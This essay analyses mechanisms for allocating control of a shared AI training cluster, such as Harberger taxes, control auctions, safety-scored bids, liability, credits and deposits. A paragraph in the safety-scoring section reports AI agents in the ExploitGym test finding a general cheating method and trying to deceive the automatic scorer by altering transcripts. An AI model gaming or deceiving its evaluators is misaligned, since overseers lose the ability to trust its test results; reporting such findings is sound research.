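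Strnad compares some of these organisations to towns whose residents can leave if they dislike how the town is run, because moving costs almost nothing. But somebody whose hospital depends on vulnerable software can't sell that exposure. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) assume the opposite, that people affected by a sale can't "escape to the moon" by staying out of it.

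### Bids to keep a rival out

In Jehiel and colleagues' model, a bidder cares which rival gets the asset if the bidder loses. If the asset is worth *π* to the bidder, and the bidder would lose *α* if a particular rival got it, the most the bidder will pay to keep it from that rival is *π* + *α*. Its bid therefore depends on who it expects would win otherwise.

Suppose an established laboratory values control of the cluster at $4 billion but would lose $5 billion in profits if a certain start-up won. The start-up values control at $7 billion. A public institute values it at $6 billion and poses no threat to the laboratory. In a rising auction, the laboratory will bid up to $9 billion to stop the start-up, and it wins at about $7 billion. It pays $3 billion more than it thinks control is worth because losing to the start-up would cost it $5 billion. If the start-up had not entered, the laboratory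 would have dropped out at $4 billion and the institute would have won. Control by the institute would have produced the largest total gain for the three bidders, after subtracting losses.

Whether such a bid harms society depends on what the bidder fears. If the start-up would take the laboratory's customers by offering better models, the customers gain much of what the laboratory loses, and the bid only protects an established firm. But a government might make the same bid because it expects the start-up's models to help criminals attack its hospitals. That bid would contain information about external harm that the partners would want. Both motives can produce the same price. At a 40 percent fee, an incumbent that feared losing $2.5 billion in profits to a challenger would declare $7.25 billion, the same as the incumbent that wanted to protect outsiders.

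Jehiel and colleagues find that a seller who knows each bidder's value and the harm each sale would do to the other bidders earns most by selling to the bidder whose value exceeds that harm by the most. If the harm outweighs the value for every bidder, the seller should keep the asset and collect payment from those who fear a sale. Their example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that others would get them. Ukraine agreed to dismantle them and in 1994 received $900 million in American aid, while Russia reportedly cancelled a similar amount of debt. A holder under a Harberger tax could not safely make such a deal, because a buyer could still force a sale afterwards.

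The problem is harder when only the bidder knows how much harm it would cause. Jehiel and colleagues prove that a bidder's chance of winning can't depend on that harm in this case. Suppose a careful bidder and a reckless one value control equally. They want the same things from the auction, since the harm falls on somebody else. If claiming to be careful improved a bidder's chances, the reckless one would claim it too. The seller therefore has to treat both as if they would cause the average harm.

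In their two-bidder example, scaled to the cluster, values and harms are each spread evenly between zero and $10 billion. A seller who wants the most revenue refuses bids from anyone who values the asset at less than $7.5 billion, compared with $5 billion if there were no harm. This cutoff turns away many harmless bidders but still admits one that values control at $8 billion and would cause $9 billion of harm. By calculation from their rule, about one sale in eight destroys value. The seller still collects $11.1 billion on average, more than the asset could be worth to anyone, because both bidders pay, each for fear of the other gaining control.

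In this model, all the harm falls on bidders, who can pay to prevent it. Hospitals don't take part in the auction, so a partner would have to bid for them.

### Why optimists about risk tend to win

A bidder that honestly tries to account for harm to outsiders still has to estimate it, and bidders who underestimate it will offer more. Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell suggested that companies bidding for oil leases tend to win the tracts they have overvalued, even if their estimates are right on average. The model in *On Competitive Bidding* supports the idea well beyond oil. According to Bazerman and Samuelson's *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, the curse gets worse when the value is more uncertain and when more bidders compete.

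Oil companies that overbid lose their own money, so they have reason to learn to bid less. But a controller that underestimates the danger to outsiders may never lose money from the mistake, and may never discover it if no disaster happens while it is in charge.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the problem doesn't depend on selfishness. They imagine several people who all want to do good, each able to take the same action alone. Each person estimates the action's value independently, with some error. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single person wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time, and at least one person in a group of four does so about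 50 percent of the time.

A forced-sale rule puts challengers in that position. The transfer discussed earlier costs society $1.5 billion. If each challenger buys only when it believes society would gain, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $1 billion, a single challenger wrongly buys about 7 percent of the time. The chance that at least one does is 29 percent with five challengers and 50 percent with ten. More challengers improve the choice when only private value matters, as in the earlier examples, but here they make a bad transfer more likely.

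These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all the challengers relied on the same flawed safety test, they would make the same mistake, and their number would matter less.

Bidders can correct for the winner's curse by asking what the asset is probably worth given that nobody else was willing to pay as much. Bostrom and colleagues recommend an equivalent adjustment. In one version of their model, when two people can act, each should do so only if the apparent benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. To make this adjustment, a challenger would need a fair idea of how many others had considered the same takeover and declined, which rival laboratories are unlikely to disclose.

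Bostrom and colleagues' first suggestion is that the partners share information and decide together. Giving each partner a veto would block too many worthwhile transfers, because the most pessimistic estimate would then decide. With the same errors, five partners would have a 29 percent chance of blocking a transfer truly worth $1.5 billion to society. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this reverse problem may occur in the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can stop a resolution.

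Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the damage. An overoptimistic chemist can pass on a new molecule because later trials exist to catch side effects, and a market economy depends on founders whose ideas most people consider worthless. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further in defending people who act alone, and remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. This defense has some force for a shared cluster, whose partners might dismiss a valuable research plan that only one of them understood. But an overconfident controller could impose its mistake on people who had no say, whereas an overconfident founder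 mostly risks the money of investors who agreed to the gamble.

### What public bodies can bid

A public institute could bid on behalf of outsiders, but its budget limits its bid, and a parliament may have set that budget years earlier for reasons unrelated to the cluster. Suppose the institute would use a year of control for medical research worth $9 billion to the public, with negligible harm, but has only $3 billion to spend. It loses to the challenger that values control at $7 billion and causes $3 billion of harm, so society gets $4 billion of value instead of $9 billion. A bank wouldn't lend the institute the difference, because the institute gives its results away and would have no revenue to repay the loan.

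A high bid backed by a large public budget can be just as misleading. A ministry with $9 billion to spend on a prestige project could outbid everyone for a programme worth $2 billion.

Governments also tend to count harm to their own residents. Suppose the incumbent is one of five partner governments, and the extra $2.5 billion of harm would fall equally on the five countries. The incumbent counts only $0.5 billion of it, so it values keeping control at $6.5 billion and declares $6.25 billion at a 40 percent fee. The $7 billion challenger buys control. Together, the five governments would have wanted to prevent the sale, but each had reason to let another pay to prevent it, and countries outside the partnership had no vote.

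### Charging bidders for expected harm

The obvious correction is to charge each controller for the harm it is expected to cause. A $0.5 billion charge would lower the incumbent's value of control to $5.5 billion, and a $3 billion charge would lower the challenger's to $4 billion. The challenger would then have no reason to buy if the incumbent set its price honestly.

The partners would need to lower the Harberger fee at the same time. If every challenger faced the $3 billion charge, only 15 percent of them would value control more than the incumbent did, so the rate at which the incumbent would declare its true value would fall from 40 to 15 percent. At the old rate, the incumbent would declare $4.25 billion. That price would keep out this challenger but let in others that ought to lose.

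With a declared price, the partners don't have to work out what control is worth to anyone. To set a harm charge, they would have to work out how much harm each bidder's control would do to outsiders, which is at least as difficult. They can't ask the bidders, for the reason Jehiel and colleagues give. They also can't use an average, because charging both organisations $1.75 billion would still leave the challenger $1 billion ahead.

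A rough estimate may be good enough, however. If the incumbent's charge is right, charging the challenger anything above $1.5 billion will stop it from outbidding the incumbent, so the partners could underestimate the challenger's harm by almost half and still make the right choice. This margin for error is more reassuring for frequent small harms than for disasters. If the $3 billion represents a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $300 billion, then $1.5 billion represents a 0.5 percent chance. Ten years without a disaster would be 90 percent likely at the higher risk and 95 percent likely at the lower, so a clean record would barely help the partners tell which estimate is right. Averaging several independent assessments would be safer than relying on one, provided the assessors didn't all make the same mistake.

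### Scoring safety in the bid

Bidders can also compete on safety as well as money. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction in which a developer's bid is the amount it spends on making its model comply with a regulator's standard. Developers don't get this money back, whatever the outcome. The regulator rejects models below a minimum score, pairs the others at random and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster approval.

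With a minimum score alone, developers spend just enough to pass. The reward gives them a reason to do more. If *v* is what the reward is worth to a developer and *F*(*z*) is the probability that it is worth less than *z* to a rival, the developer spends the cost of passing plus

*v*·*F*(*v*) − ∫₀^*v* *F*(*z*) d*z*.

For instance, if rivals' values for the reward are spread evenly between zero and $500 million, a developer that values it at $400 million spends $160 million more than the minimum. In Bornstein and colleagues' simulations of the bidding model, which involved no real developers, the reward raised spending on compliance by up to 20 percent and participation by up to 15 percent.

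Bornstein and colleagues' proof requires a single safety score that rises with spending. To test this assumption, they trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced data and found that a measure of unfairness between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one easily measured problem, but the chance that a future model will help someone attack a hospital is much harder to score. Their regulator also examines finished models, whereas the partners would have to award control before training began, when they could score only a bidder's plans and past conduct.

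They would also have to put a dollar value on each safety point. Suppose inspectors give the incumbent 90 points and the challenger 60. The incumbent's bid is $1 billion lower, so the incumbent wins only if each point is worth more than about $33 million. Based on the true difference in harm, each point should be worth about $83 million. In the control auction, the partners could subtract expected harm from each bid's score, and plan B would then beat plan A by offering the other holders a little over $7 billion. Under either method, the result would depend on a committee's estimate of harm.

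Bidders would have an incentive to improve the score by whatever means was easiest, and so might their models. Greenblatt reports that agents in the ExploitGym test found a general method of cheating within four hours. They then tried to deceive the automatic scorer and altered what appeared in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators judged that the agents seldom meant to deceive humans. Even so, a safety score is a doubtful basis for awarding a $50 billion machine if the system being tested can interfere with the score. Testing can also be hazardous. OpenAI's attempt to measure a dangerous ability led to the break-in.

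### Making controllers liable

Liability avoids part of this problem because it depends on harm that has already happened. Jehiel and colleagues assume that nobody can write contracts that depend on the size of the harm. If courts can make a controller pay for harm afterwards, a bidder that knows it is dangerous expects to pay more and so bids less, without anyone having to assess the danger in advance.

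In the example, the challenger stops outbidding the incumbent once both expect to pay for more than 40 percent of the harm they cause. At exactly 40 percent, control is worth $5.8 billion to each of them. But it is hard to get outsiders compensated for even that share. Victims have to discover who harmed them, and when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced the activity itself and contacted Hugging Face four days later. Victims may never sue over many small losses, such as the time users spent changing their access tokens. A controller also can't pay more than it owns, so deposits or insurance would have to cover the rest.

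California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and surrender any profits from them. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

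Surrendering profits would do little to correct the bidding for a cluster. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance and would cost the challenger its entire $7 billion gain, the expected penalty is $70 million, while the expected harm is $3 billion. The challenger would still outbid the incumbent. An order to change practices could achieve more, but the court would need its own estimate of the risk to decide which precautions were worth their cost.

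## Could suitable bidders raise the money, and would the market price be reliable?

An organisation with a good plan for the cluster also needs the money to bid. Under the strictest version of the control auction, plan A's bidder must post $75 billion in cash to win a $50 billion enterprise, and it needs another $5 billion to carry out the plan. That $80 billion total is more than twice what Colossus 2 had cost by August 2026. It would also cover more than two years of Anthropic's expected payments to SpaceX for computing capacity, which are about $3.1 billion a month. A leading AI company might persuade investors to put up that much, but it couldn't use the deposits to buy its own chips.

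A few states could pay. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, holds about $2 trillion. But most public money for AI comes in much smaller amounts. If the EU's 17 percent limit for gigafactories applied to a $50 billion cluster, the EU could commit at most $8.5 billion, and that money would buy computing time. Harvard's endowment, the largest of any university, was $56.9 billion in June 2025, but donors have restricted how most of it can be used. The British government started what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, less than 0.2 percent of the deposits.

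Strnad had smaller enterprises in mind. He expected bids for established DAOs to need a billion dollars or more, and hoped that venture capital firms, private equity firms and hedge funds would supply the money. His largest example, Uniswap, had a market value of about $6.4 billion in November 2024, roughly an eighth of the cluster's value. The partners could ask for less by dropping the surety deposit, but plan A's bidder would still need $32.5 billion for the other two.

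A challenger needs far less cash under a Harberger tax, because it buys only a year of control. In the earlier example, it pays $6 billion, plus a fee of $2.8 billion if it then declares a price of $7 billion. But a shortage of cash can hurt the incumbent too. Suppose the incumbent values control at $6 billion but can spare only $1.5 billion for the fee. At a 40 percent rate, it can't declare a price above $3.75 billion. A challenger that values control at $4 billion can take it, and that transfer would destroy $2 billion of value.

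### How the cost of money picks the winner

A successful controller gets its deposits back but has to finance them in the meantime. If the deposits earn nothing and capital costs 5 percent a year, financing the $50 billion in value and surety deposits for a year would cost $2.5 billion, as much as plan A's bidder expected to earn.

If both bidders pay that rate, plan A still wins and its bidder still earns $2.5 billion. The other unit holders bear the cost, because plan B's bidder can now offer them only $5 billion, and plan A's bidder only has to beat that offer.

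The ranking changes if plan B's bidder can borrow at a lower rate. At 10 percent, plan A's bidder would pay $5 billion to finance the deposits, which leaves $5 billion to offer. At 3 percent, plan B's bidder would pay $1.5 billion and could offer $6 billion. Plan B would win, although plan A would have produced $2.5 billion more before financing costs. A gap of just over five percentage points for one year would reverse the result, and a start-up or a research institute could easily face a gap that wide when bidding against a rich state.

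A bidder that can't borrow at all can't compete. If that left plan B's bidder alone in the auction, and the partners had capped the winner's share of the units at 80 percent, plan B's bidder could take 80 percent of the $20 billion gain. The other holders would get $4 billion instead of $7.5 billion.

### Joint bids and cartels

Bidders who are short of money could bid jointly. Strnad would let an entrepreneur with ideas but little money form a bidding group with investors, pooling their deposits and sharing control. A public institute could likewise join a sovereign fund to bid for a cluster. But the fund would want a return, so it would be no more help than a bank to an institute that gives its results away.

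Joint bidding also reduces the number of competing bids, and a cluster has few possible bidders to begin with. The amounts in the table are averages in billions of dollars, calculated by assuming that each bidder's best plan would produce a surplus between zero and $10 billion, with every amount equally likely, and ignoring the cap on the winner's share.

| Bidders | Surplus from the best plan | Promised to other holders | Kept by the winner |
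|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Five | 8.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Ten | 9.1 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Five, of whom four collude | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

In the last row, the four colluders send only their strongest member to bid. The best plan still wins, but the other holders receive almost a third less than they would have with competition.

With only two bidders, collusion is simpler still. Plan A's bidder could pay plan B's to stay away, then take 80 percent of the units and make $7 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Plan B's bidder would have earned nothing by competing, so it would gain from accepting any share of the extra $4.5 billion.

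An open, rising auction makes such a deal easy to keep. If plan B's bidder broke the deal, plan A's bidder could raise its offer and win. Strnad notes that a sealed auction in which winners pay their own bids is harder to rig, since a colluder can secretly bid a little more than the agreed amount. But a sealed auction may not pick the best plan when bidders differ in skill or in their attitude to risk.

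Strnad also doubts that software could distinguish a cartel from a joint bid with a legitimate purpose. A consortium is better placed than a DAO to tell them apart because it knows who its members are and can require them to disclose side agreements. But its members negotiate with each other about the machine all year, and those talks could easily include a promise to stay out of the next auction.

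### The price of a closer look

Preparing a serious bid costs money even for a bidder that loses. In *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, Bulow and Klemperer (2009) study the sale of a company when each potential buyer must pay to learn what the company is worth to it. They compare an auction, in which buyers decide whether to pay before any bidding starts, with a sequential sale, in which each newcomer sees the current offer before deciding. The sequential sale is more efficient because fewer newcomers spend money on a contest they are likely to lose, but an early bidder can exploit it by making a high offer that deters the rest.

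Suppose it costs $200 million to assess the cluster, and a newcomer's value for a year of control is equally likely to be anything up to $10 billion. If the newcomer knew that the current bidder's value was $8 billion, it would expect to gain $200 million from competing, which would only just cover the assessment. It would stay out if it knew that the current bidder's value was any higher. But the newcomer sees only the current bidder's opening offer. Under Bulow and Klemperer's model, these figures imply that a high opening offer would deter the newcomer even if every bidder with a value above about $6.5 billion would make the same offer. Some newcomers that would value the cluster more than the current bidder does therefore never assess it.

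Sellers usually earn more from the auction because it draws more bidders. In a poll that Bulow and Klemperer cite, about 80 percent of private equity firms preferred auctions when selling, and about 90 percent preferred to avoid them when buying. Strnad's design has features of both kinds of sale, since one party opens the bidding and others then have a fixed time to respond. If that time is too short to inspect a training cluster, a strong first bid could win unopposed. The partners could offer to pay part of a rival's inspection costs. Bulow and Klemperer find that the threat of such a subsidy is often enough to raise the first offer, if the seller knows enough to set the subsidy well.

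A declared price avoids part of this problem because the incumbent can't raise it in response to an offer. A lone challenger facing a $6 billion price expects to gain $800 million before inspection costs, so paying $200 million to inspect is worthwhile.

### A price worth manipulating

Unlike a Harberger tax, the control auction needs a stock market, because the unit price determines what the winner pays for its units and how much of its deposits it gets back.

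Under plan A, the controller owns half of the 100 million units and has promised a price of $650. If the price is $550 when its term ends, it forfeits $5 billion. If it can push the price to $600 on settlement day, it saves $2.5 billion. Suppose governments hold 40 million of the other units and never sell, so only 10 million trade. If buying 2 million of those raised the price by $50, the controller would pay an average of $575 for units worth $550 and lose about $50 million when the price fell back.

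To counter this, Strnad proposes using an average price over a longer period. The controller would then have to keep buying as other traders sold. But if the controller had to buy another 200,000 units a day for 30 days at $600, it would lose a further $300 million, and the manipulation would still be very profitable. Averaging works better in a busy market, where informed traders would bet against an inflated price. Strnad cites evidence that schemes to inflate prices have less effect on large, heavily traded cryptocurrencies.

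The cap on the winner's holding ensures that others own some of the units, but it can't make those owners trade. If they are ministries that regard their units as strategic assets, the market for units could be only about as deep as the market for a small company's stock, even if the winner stays within the cap.

A bidder may want to push the price down before an auction, because the winner buys its units at the starting price. An unopposed bidder entitled to 80 percent of the units would save $1.6 billion if the price were $20 lower. If plan B's bidder were also competing, plan A's bidder would gain nothing from the lower price, because it would raise each bidder's possible offer by the same $2 billion. A rival bidder is therefore the best protection against this manipulation, but a cluster may not have one.

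### Hidden stakes

The auction ranks bids by what they leave to everyone except the bidder, so a bidder gains by hiding units it already owns. It can do this through a swap, where a bank holds the units in its own name but passes their gains and losses to the bidder. Suppose plan B's bidder secretly holds slightly more than a quarter of the units this way. Its profit on them lets it openly claim less, so it can appear to offer the other holders more than the $10 billion that plan A's bidder can afford. About a quarter of that offer would go to plan B's bidder.

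Strnad considers paying a bounty to anyone who exposes a concealed stake, with the bidder forfeiting the units. The bank on the other side of the swap would be well placed to claim the bounty. He finds a remedy he calls a flush sale more promising. The code buys every unit the winner hasn't declared, at the starting price, then sells the units the winner isn't entitled to keep to the winner's rivals and other investors. Buyers must register and show that they have no connection to the winner. Any profit on the resale goes to registered former holders, so the winner can't collect it on units it concealed.

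The remedy would make the shortage of cash worse. A winner without a declared stake would have to pay for all the units at first, so its purchase deposit would rise from $25 billion to $50 billion and its total deposits to $100 billion. Every partner government would also have to sell its whole stake and try to buy it back.

### Whether a consortium's shares would do

A government that joined the project to secure a permanent stake would probably refuse even the standard auction's forced sale. Restrictions on foreign ownership, such as a requirement of European control like the one for gigafactory Coordinators, would shrink both the pool of bidders and the market for the cluster's units.

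The partners could keep their founding shares and sell the public separate units that carry a right to the cluster's revenue. These units might trade widely, but their price would reflect expected rents and product sales much more than the governments' reasons for joining.

Traders also need information about the controller's work to price the units accurately. A controller with a promising new training method has reason to hide it from competitors, so the units may look overpriced to outsiders, or their price may fall, while the work is going well. Strnad discusses a DAO in this position and expects its managers to find backers confidentially and outbid any challenger. A cluster's controller would have to reveal the method to investors able to put up tens of billions of dollars, some of whom would probably own shares in rival laboratories. The unit price would also move with the whole AI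 industry, so a slump elsewhere could make a competent controller lose its deposits.

A listed company with many shareholders and regular accounts might meet Strnad's conditions. A consortium of governments training secret models seems unlikely to.

### Bidding without money

If cash favours the rich and a market price is unreliable, the partners could bid with something else. Ivan Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) describes an auction for time on a PDP-1 computer at Harvard. The price rose and fell with demand, and the rules gave more important projects better access. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, call it the earliest such market they know of. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) reports that people ran the auction by hand and that only one person could use the machine at a time. The winner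 of a block of time therefore directed the whole computer, so the auction is a closer precedent for control than most later markets in computing.

Modern versions often use "karma", credits that members can't sell. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes a basic scheme in which the highest bidder gets priority and pays its bid, which the system shares among the members. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a system in which everyone can start with the same amount. Bidding heavily leaves a member with less to bid later, so it has a reason to save its credits for when it needs the resource most.

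Suppose four partners start with equal credits and bid for control each year, and a year's control is equally likely to be worth anything up to $10 billion to each partner. Taking turns would give each partner an average of $1.25 billion a year. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) studies a version in which the credits in the winning bid disappear. Its formula implies that over many rounds each partner can secure close to $2 billion a year, even if the other three conspire against it. The paper also proves that at any equilibrium, no other way of sharing the resource could improve every partner's long-run result by more than 28.3 percent.

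Credits thus fix two of the problems described above. A public institute no longer loses to a company just because the company is richer, and a cartel can't push a careful member below its guaranteed share.

But credits can't show whose need is greater. Suppose a company's yearly value for control ranges up to $10 billion and an institute's only up to $1 billion. With equal credits, each directs the cluster half the time, and the average yearly value is about $3.7 billion. If control always went to whichever valued it more, the average would be $5 billion. Whether the partners should regret the difference depends on whether the institute's figure reflects what its science is worth to the public.

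### Long jobs and few turns

AuYoung and colleagues deployed two credit auctions, with mixed results. One of them, Bellagio, sold extra processing time on PlanetLab, a research network of more than 800 machines at over 400 sites. Each site received 100 credits for every machine it contributed. The market attracted only 23 bids and closed within months, mainly because users could get ordinary access for free.

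Mirage did better, with 322 bids in six months. It was the only way to use a set of 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory. To stop members from hoarding, it taxed savings above a set level at 5 percent every four hours. Individual users' bids varied by up to four orders of magnitude, which suggests that some jobs mattered far more to them than others.

Mirage's users also learned to exploit its rules. One user bid about 0.51 credits per sensor-hour for 97 sensors over 32 hours. A rival blocked that bid by offering 0.81 for 40 of the sensors over four hours, then got the other 57 for almost nothing, which works out to 0.35 per sensor-hour overall. At busy times, short jobs kept filling the gaps in the schedule, and no job longer than two hours could get a slot until the operators changed the rules. A nine-month training run could face the same problem on a cluster that also accepted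 short jobs.

*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) designs a credit system for equipment that people need for long, uninterrupted periods. It sets a minimum price for any booking longer than one round. Without that minimum, somebody could reserve a machine for few credits in a quiet month and block more valuable work for a year.

Suppose four equal partners share the cluster for 144 months and receive 36 credits each, one for every month of their fair share. Banerjee and colleagues' best minimum price is two credits a month. At that price, a partner can buy 18 months, enough for two nine-month runs, and its rivals can use their 108 credits to block at most 54 months. At a higher price each partner could buy too little time, and at a lower one its rivals could block too much. The rule guarantees each partner half of what it could achieve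 by choosing its fair share of months without competition, less a margin for bad luck, and no system without money can guarantee everyone more.

The margin grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so it becomes negligible over thousands of bookings. It still matters a great deal over 144 months, which have room for only 16 full-length runs. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* recommends credits for decisions that recur frequently, such as daily, with no foreseeable end. Control of a cluster changes rarely, and the chips may wear out before a partner can spend the credits it has saved.

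### What credits can't pay for

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that karma is valuable only because it gives access to the resource. An outside challenger has no karma, so a market that uses it gives up the openness that both the Harberger tax and the control auction were meant to provide.

Credits also can't properly compensate a controller that loses control of the cluster. If it spent $300 million on a better network, credits would improve its chance of directing the cluster later but wouldn't pay the contractors. A partner that plans to leave the project would get nothing useful. Letting members sell credits for cash would solve this, but the richest bidder could then buy them up. Even if sales were banned, a member could win control with credits and rent the hours to a company for cash. A public institute might welcome the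 income, but the company's work would be back on the machine.

Csóka suggests combining credits with limited payments in real money. On a cluster, credits could determine whose turn it is, while cash could pay for improvements and back the controller's promises. Credits would make especially poor deposits because, if a controller wrecked the cluster and forfeited them, the other partners would only gain the right to more time on the wrecked cluster.

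## Would deposits stop a controller from causing or neglecting harm?

Strnad designed his deposits mainly to deal with a controller that makes money when the enterprise fails, and they should deter most attempts to profit this way. They protect outsiders much less, because the sum at risk is limited and the controller loses it only if the market price falls short. A Harberger tax involves no deposit, so the controller risks only the price that the next buyer will pay.

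### Betting on failure

Plan A's controller owns 50 million units, worth $25 billion at the starting price, but it can pass the risk of a collapse to somebody else. Strnad describes a way to do this with two options. The controller sells a call, which gives another trader the right to buy its units at a fixed price, and buys a put, which gives it the right to sell them at a fixed price. It gives up its gains through the call and avoids losses through the put, and the pair costs almost nothing. The controller can then sell more units short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

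At the strictest setting, the value and surety deposits total $50 billion. If the controller has hedged its own units, shorts another 20 million at $500 and drives the price to zero, it makes $10 billion on the short sale and loses $50 billion in deposits. To profit, it would have to short more than the 100 million units that exist. With half the starting value on deposit, the threshold falls to 50 million.

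Hedging the deposits costs more than hedging the units. To cover the value deposit, the controller would buy puts at $650 and sell puts at $500 on the 50 million units that others hold. If traders think the price is equally likely to end at $500 or $650, this costs $75 per unit, or $3.75 billion, which is half the deposit. To cover the surety deposit, the controller would need puts that pay up to another $42.5 billion. Strnad expects these to be expensive too, and hard to buy in that quantity without pushing the unit price down.

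The expense is the less reliable of these two obstacles because the price of a put depends on how likely its sellers think a collapse is. If they estimate the chance at 2 percent, a fair price for $42.5 billion of cover is $0.85 billion, a bargain for a buyer that knows the collapse is coming. The size of the position protects the partners better, since few firms could sell that much cover, and they would ask why the organisation running the cluster wanted it. A consortium can also forbid such contracts and audit its controller, which would be difficult in an anonymous DAO.

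Under the refund rules, a saboteur can lose less money by doing damage that a challenger can repair. Strnad returns the whole surety deposit if the next winner promises at least the original starting price, because such a promise from an independent bidder suggests that the outgoing controller did no serious damage. But serious damage may be repairable. Suppose the controller deletes the operating software and dismisses the crew, and the price falls to $400. A challenger that can repair the damage wins with a claim of $600. The outgoing controller then forfeits only $2.5 billion, but it would have made $3 billion if it had shorted 30 million units and closed the position before the challenger's bid raised the price.

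Strnad argues that when destruction takes time, informed rivals will step in and stop it at the controller's expense. But in this example, most of the deposits are released when rivals step in. The partners could prevent this by keeping the surety deposit until an inspector determines why the price fell.

Some saboteurs could profit without trading the cluster's units. Strnad mentions that a competitor may have its own reasons to destroy an enterprise. If a rival laboratory worth $1 trillion expected the cluster's failure to raise its value by 6 percent, it would expect to gain $60 billion, which is more than the deposits would cost it.

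### What $50 billion leaves uncovered

A controller can also harm outsiders while the cluster prospers. Suppose it lets criminals use a model to cause $200 billion of losses to hospitals and other businesses. A $50 billion deposit would equal only a quarter of those losses, and the victims would receive none of it because forfeited deposits go to the other unit holders.

The deterrent also depends on whether anyone can trace the misuse to the controller. If investigators trace it one time in ten, the controller expects to lose $5 billion, so the deposit deters only misuse that would bring in less than that. For the controller to expect to lose the full $200 billion of harm, the partners would have to require a deposit of $2 trillion, which is the harm divided by the chance of tracing the misuse.

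| Chance of tracing the misuse | Gains that a $50 billion deposit deters | Deposit that would match $200 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Below $50 billion | $200 billion |
| One in two | Below $25 billion | $400 billion |
| One in ten | Below $5 billion | $2 trillion |

These figures make the auction look more effective than it is, because they assume that the controller loses the full deposit whenever investigators trace the harm. The loss depends on the unit price. If the scandal pushed the price from $500 to $450, the controller would lose the $7.5 billion value deposit but keep the whole surety deposit. If the misuse was profitable and stayed secret, the price might reach $650 and the controller would get both deposits back in full.

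Victims could sue but might find little to collect. Strnad notes that participants in a DAO can use a limited liability company or a similar legal form, and that a controller might particularly want one because the controller is so visible. Once such a company has paid out its profits and closed, the deposit may be the only money left to claim.

### Taking the models along

Strnad doesn't discuss copied models. The closest case he analyses is a treasury raid, in which someone wins control of a DAO and takes its reserves. He argues that a raid through the auction wouldn't pay, because the enterprise loses about as much value as the raider takes, the unit price falls accordingly, and the raider's deposits go to the other holders.

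Copying a model doesn't remove the original, so the price may hardly move. If a model is worth $9 billion to the cluster's owners as long as nobody else has it, and a competing service based on a copy would take a third of that value, the cluster becomes worth $3 billion less, or $30 per unit. A controller that had promised a price of $650 would forfeit $1.5 billion if the price ended at $620, and would lose another $1.5 billion on its own units if it hadn't hedged them. But the price falls only if traders find out about the copy. If the chance of that happening before the refund is one in ten, a hedged controller expects to lose $150 million for a copy that might earn it billions.

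Strnad is not very worried about managers who quietly divert money, for instance by overpaying contractors connected to them, because the money still exists and investors who expect the practice can give the managers a smaller stake in return. The partners could treat the copying of models the same way, by assuming that every controller will leave with copies of its models and counting them as part of its pay.

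That might be fair among the partners, but it would leave outsiders more exposed. Each copy is another chance for thieves to steal the model or for a new user to strip out its safeguards. By the time either happened, the controller would probably have its deposits back. Under a Harberger tax, it would also have collected its declared price, although challengers would offer less for a cluster if they expected to share its latest model with the seller.

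### The last months of control

Weyl and Zhang warn that if a government auctioned fisheries or oilfields every year, the winners would tend to catch too many fish or pump too much oil, because someone else would bear the later loss. A departing controller can similarly neglect safeguards by laying off monitoring staff, putting off software repairs and leaving old passwords in place. Suppose this saves it $200 million over its final three months.

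A Harberger tax normally discourages such behaviour, because fewer challengers will pay the declared price for a neglected machine. But if the partners adopt Posner and Weyl's protected period, a buyer can lock in a price months before taking over. Once the price is locked in, the outgoing controller will receive its $6 billion whatever condition it leaves the cluster in, and it keeps the whole $200 million. The partners would then need another way to make the controller look after the cluster until it leaves.

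In a control auction, the greater danger is a rush to meet the promised price. Suppose the unit price stands at $600 shortly before the time limit, and the controller needs two more months to test a new model properly. Releasing the model untested would raise the price to $650, saving the controller $2.5 billion in forfeits and adding $2.5 billion to the value of its units. It would also carry a 3 percent chance of causing the $200 billion loss, an expected harm of $6 billion. Even if the controller had to forfeit the full $50 billion whenever investigators traced a disaster to it, its expected loss would be only $150 million, so it would release the model. Once its deposits were returned, the auction's rules would impose no further penalty for a disaster.

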